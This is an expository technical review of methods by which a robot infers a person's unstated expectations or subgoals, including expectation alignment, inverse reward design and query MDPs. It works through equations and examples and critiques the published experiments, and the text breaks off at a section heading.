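People leave some things out of their instructions because they think those things are impossible or bound to happen, and an answer model doesn't help a robot with these omissions. In expectation alignment, the robot uses a belief model to work back from the person's instructions to what they must have expected. Mechergui and Sreedharan timed this method against MMRQ-*k*.

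### Rewards written for a different version of the task

Expectation alignment assumes that the person has an outcome in mind, which consists of limits on occupancy frequencies. "Stay off the carpet" becomes $x(\text{carpet})=0$, and "go to the kitchen" becomes $x(\text{kitchen})>0$, where $x(s)$ is the total frequency of state $s$ over all actions. The person doesn't give the robot a list of these limits. The list could be very long, and they would probably leave out anything they thought impossible.

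The person writes a reward function and checks it against the task as they believe it to be. They are satisfied if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations in that version of the task. But the robot's version may have different actions or transition probabilities. The reward function is misspecified if an optimal policy in the robot's version breaks at least one expectation.

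Looking for a "true" reward function that leads to the right behaviour in both versions may not solve the problem, because Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no such function. In their example, a person has mixed up two switches, one for a light and one for an alarm. The person wants the light on and thinks the left switch controls it, so they reward the robot for pressing that switch, which actually sets off the alarm. Rewarding the right switch would work, but the person would reject this because they would expect it to set off the alarm.

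In this simplified version, the person could avoid the problem by rewarding the robot whenever the light is on, whichever switch it presses. But rewarding outcomes doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the robot has to visit both the kitchen and the study, and gets a fixed reward for each step it spends in a room. The person believes that the robot enters through the kitchen and can go on to the study but not return. The study must then have the higher reward, or the robot could stay in the kitchen forever. In fact, the robot enters through the study and can go on to the kitchen but not return, so the kitchen must have the higher reward. No pair of rewards works in both versions, although the person expects the robot to visit both rooms in each.

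### From the reward function to a list of candidates

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles expectations that the robot must avoid forbidden states and visit goal states. It assumes that the person expects the robot to plan perfectly. Every optimal policy in the belief model must therefore avoid all the forbidden states and visit all the goal states, because otherwise the person would have noticed and changed the reward function.

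The robot can't identify the exact sets from this, but it can list candidates. A state is a candidate forbidden state if no optimal policy in the belief model visits it, and a candidate goal state if every optimal policy does. Looking for low and high rewards would be less reliable, because people also use rewards to steer a robot, for example by rewarding a doorway because it is on the way, and they may give no reward to a state they take for granted.

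The algorithm runs two LP tests on each state $s_i$. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy in the belief model. The test for forbidden states is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ r\cdot x+\alpha\,x(s_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot x=V^*,$$

together with the usual constraints on occupancy frequencies, using the transition probabilities the person believes in. The equality restricts the search to optimal policies, and the positive number $\alpha$ favours those that visit $s_i$. If $x(s_i)$ is still 0, the state is a candidate forbidden state. For the goal test, the program checks whether any policy satisfies both $r\cdot x=V^*$ and $x(s_i)=0$. If none does, the state is a candidate goal state.

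A 12 × 12 grid has 144 cells, so with one state per cell, the robot runs 288 tests before it can ask anything. It also needs one LP to find $V^*$.

Half of these tests are unnecessary because the LP for $V^*$ already produces one optimal policy. A state that this policy visits can't be a candidate forbidden state, and a state that it doesn't visit can't be a candidate goal state, so each state needs only one further test. A program that records all the optimal actions in each state could find both sets of candidates by tracing paths through those actions, without solving any more LPs.

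### Asking only about conflicts

The robot next looks for a policy in its own model of the task that visits every candidate goal state and avoids every candidate forbidden state. Each candidate $s$ has a variable $d_s\ge 0$, which measures how far the policy falls short. As printed in the paper, the LP minimises the total $\sum_s d_s$ subject to

$$x(s)=d_s\ \text{ for candidate forbidden states},\qquad x(s)+d_s\ge 0\ \text{ for candidate goal states},$$

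and the constraints on occupancy frequencies, now with the robot's own transition probabilities.

If every $d_s$ is 0, the robot follows the policy without asking anything. Otherwise, for each state with a positive $d_s$, it asks "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit it?" A yes makes the expectation a strict constraint, and a no removes it. The robot then solves the LP again. It stops when it finds a policy without conflicts, when the LP has no solution, or when it has no candidates left to ask about.

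In the carpet example from the first section, the person believes that the door to the carpeted room is locked. Every optimal policy in their version of the task uses the passage, so the carpet is a candidate forbidden state and all the other states are candidate goal states. The robot can satisfy all these expectations by taking the passage, so it asks nothing and never learns whether it could have crossed the carpet, which would have been worth 0.81 more. MMRQ-*k* would ask about the carpet, because permission to cross it could improve the plan.

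Suppose instead that the person thinks boxes are blocking the passage and expects the robot to cross the carpet. In reality, the passage is clear and the carpeted room is locked.

| State | Candidate | On the route through the passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Goal | Visited | – |
| Carpet | Goal | Missed | Do I need to visit the carpet? |
| First spot in the passage | Forbidden | Visited | Do I need to avoid this spot? |
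| Second spot in the passage | Forbidden | Visited | Do I need to avoid this spot? |
| Kitchen | Goal | Visited | – |
| End state | Goal | Visited | – |

If the person only wants the switch turned off, they answer no three times and the robot takes the passage. The algorithm treats each state separately, so the person gets two questions about the same passage, which they may find odd.

The algorithm's LP minimises discounted visits to candidate forbidden states, not the number of questions, so a conflict late in the plan counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a route that crosses one candidate forbidden state after the first step has a total of 0.9. A route that crosses three of them after 12, 13 and 14 steps has a total of 0.77. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot chooses the second and asks three questions instead of one.

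### A goal constraint that always holds

The printed constraint for candidate goal states, $x(s)+d_s\ge 0$, appears to be a mistake. Neither term can be negative, so every policy satisfies it. Once the person confirms a goal state, the constraint becomes $x(s)\ge 0$, which is also always true. If the robot in the last example followed these constraints as printed and was able to wait, it could stand in the hall forever, avoiding both spots in the passage, asking no questions and never turning off the switch.

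The paper defines a goal state by $x(s)>0$, so the intention is clear, and the program used in the experiments may well have been correct. An LP can't use a strict inequality, but it can require $x(s)+d_s\ge\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon>0$.

The threshold $\varepsilon$ must be chosen carefully. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a state that the robot passes through once after 22 steps counts as missed, because its frequency is 0.098. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, missing the kitchen adds at most 0.01 to the total, while walking through the passage adds 1.71. The robot would therefore also ask whether it needs to visit the kitchen, even though that visit is the purpose of the task.

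LPs can also return policies that choose actions at random. A robot that went to the kitchen on only one run in 50 would still meet a threshold of 0.01. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which every run that reaches the goal must pass through each required state.

### Inverse reward design

The other method in the comparison was a simplified form of inverse reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents the original method, which is meant for robots that encounter something their designer did not anticipate. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to drive over dirt and grass, but the robot then comes across lava. Because the reward function includes no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally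 may drive through it.

In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she wrote down and $w$ for the weights she really wants, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}.$$

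Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the expected feature totals when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. This is an answer model in which the answer is a whole reward function.

Suppose the robot knows that each square of dirt costs 1 and each square of grass costs 3, and thinks a square of lava is equally likely to cost 0 or 10. The designer's environment had no lava, so the best behaviour there is the same in both cases, and the written reward function doesn't make either cost more likely. The robot must now choose between a direct route over four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over eight squares of dirt.

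| Route | Cost if lava is harmless | Cost if lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 4 | 14 |
| Around the lava | 8 | 8 |

A risk-averse robot takes the detour, which costs at most 8. Planning for the worst case is the maximin criterion described earlier. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a set of baseline features.

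The inference can take a lot of computation. To turn the formula into a probability, the robot has to work out how well every other reward function the designer could have written would have worked, which means solving a separate planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this work by sampling a limited number of reward functions. They also offer a shortcut that treats the written reward function as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

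Mechergui and Sreedharan object that inverse reward design looks for a single reward function that suits both the designer's environment and the real one. Their theorem shows that such a function may not exist when the person is wrong about how the task works. In the lava example, by contrast, the designer was right about dirt and grass but hadn't thought of lava.

### The timed comparison

The comparison used five kinds of grid, each in four sizes. In every problem, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. Mechergui and Sreedharan created each belief model by making small changes to the true task:

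- In Walkway, the person doesn't know that the robot can use a moving walkway.
- In Obstacles, they are wrong about the obstacles.
- In Four Rooms, they may think that the robot can't use certain doors.
- In Puddle, they may be wrong about where the different types of terrain are.
- In Maze, they may be wrong about which paths are open.

Each method had 30 minutes per problem on a computer with 16 processors. MMRQ-*k* could ask about two features at a time and started with every feature unknown. MMRQ-*k* ran out of time on every problem while computing dominating policies. The table gives the average results for the other two methods on the largest grid of each kind.

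| Grid | Questions (expectation alignment) | Time (expectation alignment) | Expectations broken (simplified inverse reward design) | Time (simplified inverse reward design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 seconds | 3.6 | 0.46 seconds |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 seconds | 6 | 0.45 seconds |
| Four Rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 seconds | 1 | 0.73 seconds |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 seconds | 1.3 | 0.57 seconds |
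| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 seconds | 1.42 | 0.24 seconds |

Expectation alignment never took more than 225 seconds on average, and the robot asked about only a small share of the states. Even the 14.25 questions in Walkway covered 12% of the grid. In Puddle, the number of questions fell from 5 on the 7 × 7 grid to 2.44 on the 11 × 11 grid, so larger grids didn't always require more questions. The number also varied a lot between problems of the same size, with a standard deviation of 6.27 in the largest Maze.

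Mechergui and Sreedharan report using five random problems for each size, but 12 of the 20 average question counts can't be averages of five whole numbers. An average of 14.25, for example, requires a multiple of four problems. Some averages must therefore cover more or fewer than five problems. This doesn't affect the large difference in computing time, but it makes small differences in question counts hard to interpret.

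### Why MMRQ-*k* solved nothing

MMRQ-*k* failed even on the smallest maze, a 3 × 3 grid. But in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, it worked on a 6 × 6 grid with ten unknown carpets, so grid size alone can't explain the failure.

If each of the nine cells in the small maze were one unknown feature, there would be 2⁹ = 512 patterns of permission. The simplified inverse reward design solved one planning problem on this grid in about 0.025 seconds, so 512 problems of that size would take about 13 seconds. But MMRQ-*k* must also track which features the robot has changed. Nine positions combined with nine yes-or-no features give 4,608 states, so each plan would take much longer. The result depends heavily on how the researchers translated the grids into features.

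Starting with every feature unknown is also the hardest case for MMRQ-*k*. If literally every feature were unknown, that would include the robot's own position, so the robot could not move without permission. A designer would normally tell the robot that it may move around, and the robot would ask only about objects such as doors and carpets.

The two methods also solve different problems. MMRQ-*k* starts with a safe plan and searches for the question that could improve it most. Expectation alignment searches for any plan that fits the person's expectations, and its final LP doesn't include the reward. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 sequel would have been a closer match because it also searches for an acceptable plan when the robot has none, but the comparison didn't include it.

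The comparison is good evidence that planning for every pattern of permission is impractical when almost everything is unknown. It does not show that asking questions is too slow in general, because expectation alignment also asks questions. It also does not show which method asks fewer questions, because MMRQ-*k* never chose a question to ask.

### What the belief model contributes

Judging by the times, the belief model did not make expectation alignment fast. On the largest Four Rooms grid, the simplified inverse reward design solved one planning problem in 0.73 seconds. At that speed, the 288 tests in the belief model would take 210 seconds, or 93% of the total time for expectation alignment. The person would wait about three and a half minutes for the first question and then less than a second for each new round.

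The method is faster than MMRQ-*k* because it solves one LP per round and asks about the conflicts, instead of comparing possible questions and planning for every combination of answers. A robot could do the same without a belief model by treating every state except the start and the goal as possibly forbidden. It would then skip all 288 tests.

But it would ask more questions. A robot crossing a 12 × 12 grid from corner to corner, moving one square at a time, has to pass through at least 21 cells between the start and the goal, and it would have to ask about each one. With the belief model, it needed 4.44 questions on average on the largest Four Rooms grid, although many of the routes there were probably shorter. In this test, the belief model seems to save the person's time but require more computing. A fairer comparison would run the same algorithm with and without the belief model, or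 give MMRQ-*k* the same information about the person's beliefs.

The robot also received the belief model without having to learn it. Mechergui and Sreedharan justify this by pointing to existing methods for learning what people believe about a task, and they list the assumption among their limitations. Learning these beliefs from a real person would require observations or further questions, which the reported counts don't include.

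The belief model was also always correct, and the guarantee that the robot won't break an expectation depends on this. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the person knows that the carpeted room is open. If the only reward is for the switch, the best policy in this belief model takes the robot across the carpet, so the carpet becomes a candidate goal state. The robot would then cross it without asking, even if the only reason the person hadn't forbidden this was that they thought the door was locked.

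A program also answered every question from the true lists of goal and forbidden states, so no answer was wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan did no user study. People may find it easy to say whether a robot should avoid the carpet, but harder to say whether it should avoid one particular square of a grid.

### What the simplified version left out

The test of inverse reward design is weaker evidence than the test of MMRQ-*k*. To save computation, Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the inference about what the designer wants. Instead, they assigned a high reward to each candidate goal state from expectation alignment and a negative reward to each candidate forbidden state, and the robot maximised the total reward.

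Fixing the rewards removes the feature that makes inverse reward design cautious. The original robot avoids lava because it is uncertain about the penalty and plans for the possibility that it is high. With fixed rewards, the robot may accept a penalty if it gains enough elsewhere. For example, if each candidate goal state is worth 10 and each candidate forbidden state carries a penalty of 10, it will cross one forbidden state to reach two goal states. The broken expectations in the table are therefore weak evidence of how the original method would have performed.

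The times are also misleading because they don't include finding the candidate states, which requires the same 288 tests. With those tests included, the simplified version would take about as long as expectation alignment on the largest Four Rooms grid. The full method could take longer. If the robot sampled 1,000 reward functions and planned for each in 0.73 seconds, the planning would take about 12 minutes.

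Mechergui and Sreedharan compared the methods by broken expectations because the original inverse reward design method doesn't include questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had already extended that method with questions to the designer, and a comparison with the extended version could have measured the number of both questions and broken expectations.

### If the person doesn't expect perfect planning

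The main algorithm assumes that the person can work out every optimal policy for their reward function, which is unrealistic for all but simple tasks. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan replace this with a noisy-rational model, in which the person may also have a less than optimal policy in mind. The probability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\beta V^\pi(s_0)},$$

where $V^\pi(s_0)$ is its value from the start state. This has the same form as the logit answer model, but it describes which policy the person has in mind instead of how they answer a question.

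The robot then considers every policy whose probability is above some limit. A state becomes a candidate forbidden state if at least one of these policies avoids it, and a candidate goal state if at least one visits it. The LP tests change only slightly, accepting any policy above a certain value instead of requiring the highest possible value.

The same state can now be a candidate of both kinds. Suppose the person correctly believes that both the carpet and the passage are open. Under the original assumption, they expect the robot to cross the carpet, which it can do without asking. If $\beta$ is 1 and these are the only two policies, the noisy-rational model gives the carpet a probability of 69% and the passage 31%. With a limit of 20%, both policies count, so the carpet and the two spots in the passage are all candidates of both kinds. Since the robot can't both visit and avoid a state,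 it has to ask at least three questions, even though nobody is mistaken about the task.

The limit is also hard to set. To calculate the probability of one policy, the robot needs the values of all the others. A 12 × 12 grid with four possible moves in each cell has 4¹⁴⁴ deterministic policies, a number with 87 digits. A designer could choose a minimum value directly, but would then have to guess how far the person's expectations might fall short of the best plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't report any experiments with this extension.

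### Beliefs the robot doesn't know exactly

A belief model can also describe what a person thinks a robot has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers someone who sees only part of an AI system's behaviour. For each observation, the model assigns a probability to every course of events that the person thinks could have produced it. It then calculates how often the person expects each transition to have occurred, discounting later ones. These numbers are similar to occupancy frequencies, but they depend on both what the person saw and what the person believes about the task.

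Tulli and colleagues, including Sreedharan, relax the assumption that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. Their robot starts with a set of possible belief models and asks about states that the person may have considered unavoidable. Unlike the original algorithm, theirs explicitly minimises the expected number of questions, but they have not yet tested it with real users.

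## Asking only about subgoals the robot may have to skip

A tourist asks a robot guide for a route to the art museum. They are looking forward to seeing the city centre on the way, but they don't mention it or the river because they believe that every route crosses the river and passes through the centre. The robot knows that some roads are closed and that the city has a metro, so it plans a trip underground, and the tourist doesn't see the river or the centre.

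Tulli and colleagues introduce their method with an example like this. The robot works out which stops the person may be taking for granted, and it asks about them only if it can't fit them all into one plan. The version published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence includes a small user study that their 2025 preprint did not have.

### Stops that seem unavoidable

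A bottleneck state is one that every path from the start to the goal must pass through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the person's version of the task that they also want the robot to visit. The tourist may think of both the bridge and the centre as unavoidable but care only about the centre.

Whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible. Unlike expectation alignment, the method therefore doesn't have to assume that the person can plan perfectly. But it covers only places the person wants the robot to visit, not places they want it to avoid.

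In place of one known belief model, the robot has a set of possible ones. For a worked example, suppose that the tourist has one of two maps in mind:

| Belief model | Route the tourist expects | Bottlenecks between start and goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Hotel, bridge, centre, museum | Bridge, centre |
| Ferry | Hotel, port, museum | Port |

In reality, the bridge is closed. Two metro lines go to the museum, one through the centre and one through the port, and passengers can't change between them.

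### Finding the candidates

The robot first makes each belief model deterministic by turning every outcome of an action into a separate action that always succeeds. If the tourist thinks that a bus usually goes to the centre but sometimes to the park, taking the bus becomes two actions, one that leads to the centre and one that leads to the park. The possible routes stay the same, so the bottlenecks do too.

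Two people who disagree only about how often the bus goes to the park now have the same model, so even an infinite set of belief models becomes finite. The robot's set could include every possible model, so Tulli and colleagues call it a weak assumption that the set contains the right one.

In practice, the set of belief models has to be small, because a map with 16 states has up to 2²⁵⁶ deterministic versions, a 78-digit number. A complete set would also be useless, because for any state there is some map on which the only route goes through it. Every state would then be a candidate subgoal, and the models would not rule any out. The experiments used between 5 and 20 models. But if a small set leaves out what the person believes, the robot may skip a stop they wanted without asking about it.

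To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the robot gives the goal a small positive reward and the state a larger penalty. If the best plan is worth more than 0, the goal can be reached without passing through the state. Suppose the museum has a reward of 1, the bridge has a penalty of 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the bridge model, the trip is worth −2 × 0.9 + 0.729 = −1.07, so the bridge is a bottleneck. In the ferry model, the tourist reaches the museum without the bridge, and the trip is worth 0.81.

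With 20 belief models of 64 states each, the robot runs 1,280 such tests. Since the models are deterministic, a program could get the same answer by deleting the state and checking whether any route remains, which is much simpler than planning.

The robot then puts the bottlenecks from all the models into one list. In the example, these are the bridge, the centre and the port.

### Fitting the stops into one plan

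The robot next finds the largest sets of candidates that it can visit on the way to the goal. To check a set, it solves an MDP that also records which candidates it has already visited. It needs this record because it may have to act differently in the same place. If a candidate lies down a side street, for example, the robot turns at the corner the first time and walks past the corner the second time. The MDP contains a copy of every state for each combination of candidates already visited, and the robot earns a reward only if it reaches the goal after visiting every candidate in the set.

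A high value doesn't prove that a plan always makes every stop. A train might skip the centre one time in ten, and the plan would still have a high value. The robot therefore runs a second test, similar to the one for bottlenecks, to check whether the plan's own actions could ever lead to the goal without making every stop.

This check can reject a set that the robot could guarantee. Suppose the train takes 3 steps and a tram that always stops in the centre takes 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the train is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.66 and the tram only 0.35, so the best plan takes the train and fails the second test, although the tram would have passed. A large enough penalty for missing a stop would prevent this. The preprint by Tulli and colleagues includes such a penalty but doesn't specify its size. The problem doesn't arise if every action has only one possible outcome.

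In the tourist example, no set that includes the bridge is achievable. The centre and the port are each achievable alone but not together, so the largest achievable sets are {centre} and {port}.

The search in the published version starts with all the candidates and drops one at a time until the rest are achievable. As printed, it doesn't record which sets it has checked, so it can reach the same set again by dropping states in a different order. Twelve candidates have only 4,096 subsets, but in the worst case this search would run about 1.3 billion checks. The preprint mentions storing results, which avoids the repetition. It also suggests first looking for any path through the whole set, because without one the robot can reject the set immediately.

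### A planning problem made of questions

The robot now has to decide what to ask. It does this by solving another MDP, the query MDP, in which the actions are questions. Each state records which candidates the person has said they want and which they have said they don't want. Every question has a heavy penalty, and the robot stops in either of two cases:

- It can achieve everything the person might still want, including the candidates it hasn't asked about.
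- It can't achieve everything the person has already said they want, so no suitable plan exists.

If all the candidates fit into one plan from the start, the robot asks nothing and visits them all. It is then certain to achieve every implicit subgoal in its list, but it may make a long detour to places the tourist never cared about. The query MDP rewards shorter routes, but Tulli and colleagues set this reward below the penalty for a single question, so the robot never asks a question just to shorten the route.

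When the robot has to ask, it starts with the candidate subgoals that it can't achieve at all, such as crossing the bridge. As long as the tourist might want to cross the bridge, the robot can't be sure that any plan will suit them. It can avoid the question only if it first finds another reason that no suitable plan exists. If the tourist says yes to the bridge, no plan is suitable and the conversation ends, so the robot asks about it before the centre, where it would have to continue after either answer.

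The query MDP treats yes and no as equally likely. If the robot asks about the bridge first, half of the conversations end after that question. In the other half, it asks about the centre and, if the answer is yes, the port. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.75 questions. Asking about the centre first takes 2.25 questions on average, and asking about everything takes 3.

Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal for the query MDP, but the proof relies on the equal probabilities. If the tourist very probably wants to see both the centre and the port but not the bridge, the robot should ask about the centre and the port first, because two yes answers would rule out every plan. The set-cover heuristic for side effects can make the same kind of mistake.

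The query MDP also doesn't track which belief model each candidate came from. If the tourist says they want to see the centre, they must have the bridge map in mind, since the centre isn't a bottleneck on the ferry map. The port then can't be an implicit subgoal, but the robot asks about it anyway. If it tracked the source of each candidate, the average number of questions would fall from 1.75 to 1.5. The method therefore minimises the number of questions only for a simplified version of the problem.

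### How the problem grows

With $B$ bottlenecks, the query MDP has $2^B\times 2^B$ states, because each state pairs a set of bottlenecks the person wants with a set they don't want. Many of these states are impossible because they have the same bottleneck in both sets. Each bottleneck is either wanted, unwanted or not yet asked about, so only $3^B$ states are possible.

| Bottlenecks | Query MDP as defined | States without contradictions | Largest achievability check on a 64-state grid |
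|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6,561 | 16,384 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 531,441 | 262,144 |
| 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 43,046,721 | 4,194,304 |

Asking about unachievable candidates first makes the query MDP smaller, because the robot can then plan only for the rest. If 5 of 12 bottlenecks are unachievable, 3⁷ = 2,187 states remain. Asking in this order doesn't reduce the work of finding out which sets are achievable, which the robot has to do before building the query MDP.

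The robot does most of its computing before it asks the first question. The solution to the query MDP specifies what to ask after every possible answer, so the person doesn't have to wait between questions.

### Fewer questions but about the same computing time

Tulli and colleagues compared this strategy with asking about every bottleneck. They tested both on four kinds of grid, called Maze, Four Rooms, Puddle and Rocks, and ran each configuration three times. In Rocks, some rocks are valuable and others are dangerous. The table gives the average number of questions for the strategy, followed by the number for asking about every bottleneck.

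| Grid | 16 states | 36 states | 64 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | As in Maze |
| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | As in Maze |

On the largest grids, the strategy saved more than eight questions, except in Four Rooms, where it saved none. Four Rooms had 1.6 bottlenecks per belief model on average, compared with 5.8 in the other grids, so there were few to leave out.

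Computing time hardly changed. On the 64-state grids, the pruning step took between 308 and 325 seconds, and the reported speed-up was 1.05 times. This suggests that the robot that asked about everything did most of the same computing in this experiment.

A robot that asks about every bottleneck knows which stops the person wants, so it has to check only one set. Compared with that robot, the strategy takes 308 more seconds of computing and asks 8.4 fewer questions, or about 37 seconds for each question avoided. In the studies of pairwise questions described earlier, people took about 4 to 44 seconds to answer. The strategy would therefore save time overall only for people who answer slowly, although a person may still prefer waiting to answering.

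The number and difficulty of the maps also affect the computing time. In another test, finding the bottlenecks took 1.7 to 1.8 seconds with ten belief models and about half as long with five. When the share of obstacles rose from 10% to 15%, this step took 27.4 seconds in Maze and 13.7 seconds in Rocks.

A low number of questions can also mean that the robot failed to find a plan. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the robot asks fewer than two questions on average about unachievable bottlenecks, however many there are, because the first yes ends the conversation. With three such bottlenecks, it would get three noes only one time in eight. The reported averages combine conversations that ended with a plan and those that ended with proof that there was none.

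The published numbers also contain several inconsistencies:

- For Four Rooms with 16 states, the paper reports a reduction of 0.0%, with no variation between runs, although the average falls from 3.7 questions to 2.0.
- The text reports a speed-up of 1.05 times for every environment, but the table gives 1.00 for Four Rooms.
- Both rows for Rocks in the table of smaller grids have the label "36 states", although one is evidently for 16.
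- The text cites significance tests in support of the lower question counts, but the same values appear in a chart of running times.
- On the 64-state grids, the robot that asked about everything asked exactly twice as many questions as there were human bottlenecks on average (11.6 and 5.8, or 3.2 and 1.6). A list that combines several belief models should be longer than the list for one, but nothing in the method explains why it would be exactly double.

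The large saving on the 64-state grids is probably real, since three of the four environments show it. The evidence for a saving on the smaller grids is weaker, because the differences are only a few questions and the results varied widely between runs.

### Choosing questions with less planning

An earlier method, from *Goal Alignment*, avoids the query MDP. The robot has one known belief model and a plan that the person suggests. In the paper's example, the person tells the robot to make tea by climbing a ladder to fetch leaves from a cupboard. The robot can't climb, so it has to work out which results of this plan matter. The person may want good tea leaves but probably doesn't care whether the robot uses a ladder.

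The robot estimates this from the length of the plan. A result $f$ is more likely to be part of the goal if wanting it would explain why the person's plan takes as many steps as it does:

$$p(f)\propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H)-C(\hat\pi_f)|}.$$

Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the number of steps in the person's plan, and $C(\hat\pi_f)$ is the number in the shortest plan that they think would achieve both the stated goal and $f$. Suppose the person's plan takes 8 steps and $\beta$ is 1. If getting good leaves requires all 8 steps, that result gets a weight of 1, while a result that requires only 4 gets a weight of 0.02.

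The robot combines these probabilities with what it can achieve to estimate the value of each question, and asks the most valuable ones first. To save computation, it assumes that it can achieve together any results it can achieve separately. This assumption would be wrong for the centre and the port, but it affects only the order of the questions, because the robot still checks for a complete plan before it stops.

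In tests on 25 standard planning problems, the robot asked no questions in 13, because it could achieve everything the person expected. Average times ranged from 0.7 to 35 seconds. In the slowest problem, it asked an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55. The savings were small in Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges blocks (for example, 7.3 questions instead of 8). The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the query MDP, but the results suggest that a rough ordering can be useful and fast when the robot knows what the person believes.

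Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, let large language models choose the questions instead. Each model received both versions of a task and the person's plan, and had to name all the person's goals. No model asked a question unless instructed to. Asking had mixed results. Gemma identified the complete goal in 47% of Blocksworld problems with questions and 11% without them, but Qwen's rate fell from 52% to 37% with questions in Rovers, a set of problems about planetary exploration.

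The questions may have helped less because the answers were unreliable. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes added false information to its answers. In other cases it listed the goals, which left little for the questioner to work out. After asking questions, Gemma and Qwen also more often named goals that the person didn't have. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't measure how often the answers were wrong or how much harm this did.

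### One question or twenty-two?

Tulli and colleagues also asked 54 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to choose between two robots. Each participant saw both robots in one of two situations, a tour or an office. In the tour, they wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and they thought they would have to pass it because they expected to take a ferry. In the office, they asked for coffee and expected the robot to use dark roast beans from the shelf because they believed it couldn't get to the light roast.

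One robot asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions in the tour and 5 in the office. The other asked one question about a bottleneck. Participants then watched videos of the robots doing the task and chose which one they would buy.

| Situation | Questions from the two robots | Preferred the robot with one question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 22 or 1 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
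| Office | 5 or 1 | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 0.16 |
| Both | – | 37 of 54 (68.5%) | 0.009 |

This is reasonable evidence that people prefer one relevant question to 22. The office result is weaker, since it could easily be due to chance. Almost a third of participants preferred the robot that asked about everything, perhaps because they found it more thorough.

The robots followed a script, so the study shows how people react to a short or a long conversation but not whether the algorithm can produce the short one. In the simulations, the strategy usually needed two to four questions, not one. Participants also didn't have to wait five minutes for the robot to compute. No robot asked just one question that was irrelevant, so the study can't show whether people liked the choice of question or just the smaller number of questions.

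The method assumes that people always answer correctly. In the study, 68.1% of answers matched what Tulli and colleagues call optimal execution, and participants made an average of 4.08 mistakes. Tulli and colleagues also report that 18.6% of participants made two mistakes or fewer and 42.4% made exactly four. These percentages are possible with 59 participants (11 and 25 people) but not with the stated 54.

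An answer counted as a mistake if it differed from the robot's best plan, so a tourist who truthfully said they wanted to visit a station that the plan skipped would be marked wrong. For one station, 85.7% of answers were mistakes by this standard. Such answers may reveal the hidden preferences that the method is supposed to discover.

The study therefore doesn't measure how often people misreport their wishes, and it can't support the assumption that they never do. The robot asks about each stop only once, so it can't notice an error. If the tourist mistakenly says they need to cross the bridge, the robot concludes that no suitable plan exists. If they mistakenly say they don't need to see the centre, it may take them past the port instead. If people were right only 68.1% of the time, they would answer three questions in a row correctly in about 32% of conversations.

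## Planning with a hidden goal: when asking is one action among others

The only actions in the query MDP that Tulli and colleagues use are questions, so the robot asks them all before it starts the task. But a person who is already doing something also gives clues to their goal without being asked. If they walk towards the kitchen, they probably aren't going to the study. A robot can use such clues by treating the person's goal as a hidden part of the planning problem. At each step, it chooses between helping, watching for longer and asking.

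### Hidden-goal MDPs

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, define a hidden-goal MDP as

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G\rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $G$ is the set of possible goals. The person's actions are $A$ and the robot's are $A'$, which usually include doing nothing. The transition probabilities $T$ and the reward $R$ can depend on the goal, and $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the probabilities of each starting state and each goal. The person and the robot take turns and share the same reward. The robot sees everything except the goal.

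The remaining item, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, is the probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The robot can use it like an answer model, treating each of the person's actions as an answer and updating its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule.

The model is a special case of a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the planner can't see the whole state. Fern and colleagues first presented the model in 2007 as an "assistant POMDP", and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) gave it its current name.

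### Ask, act or watch?

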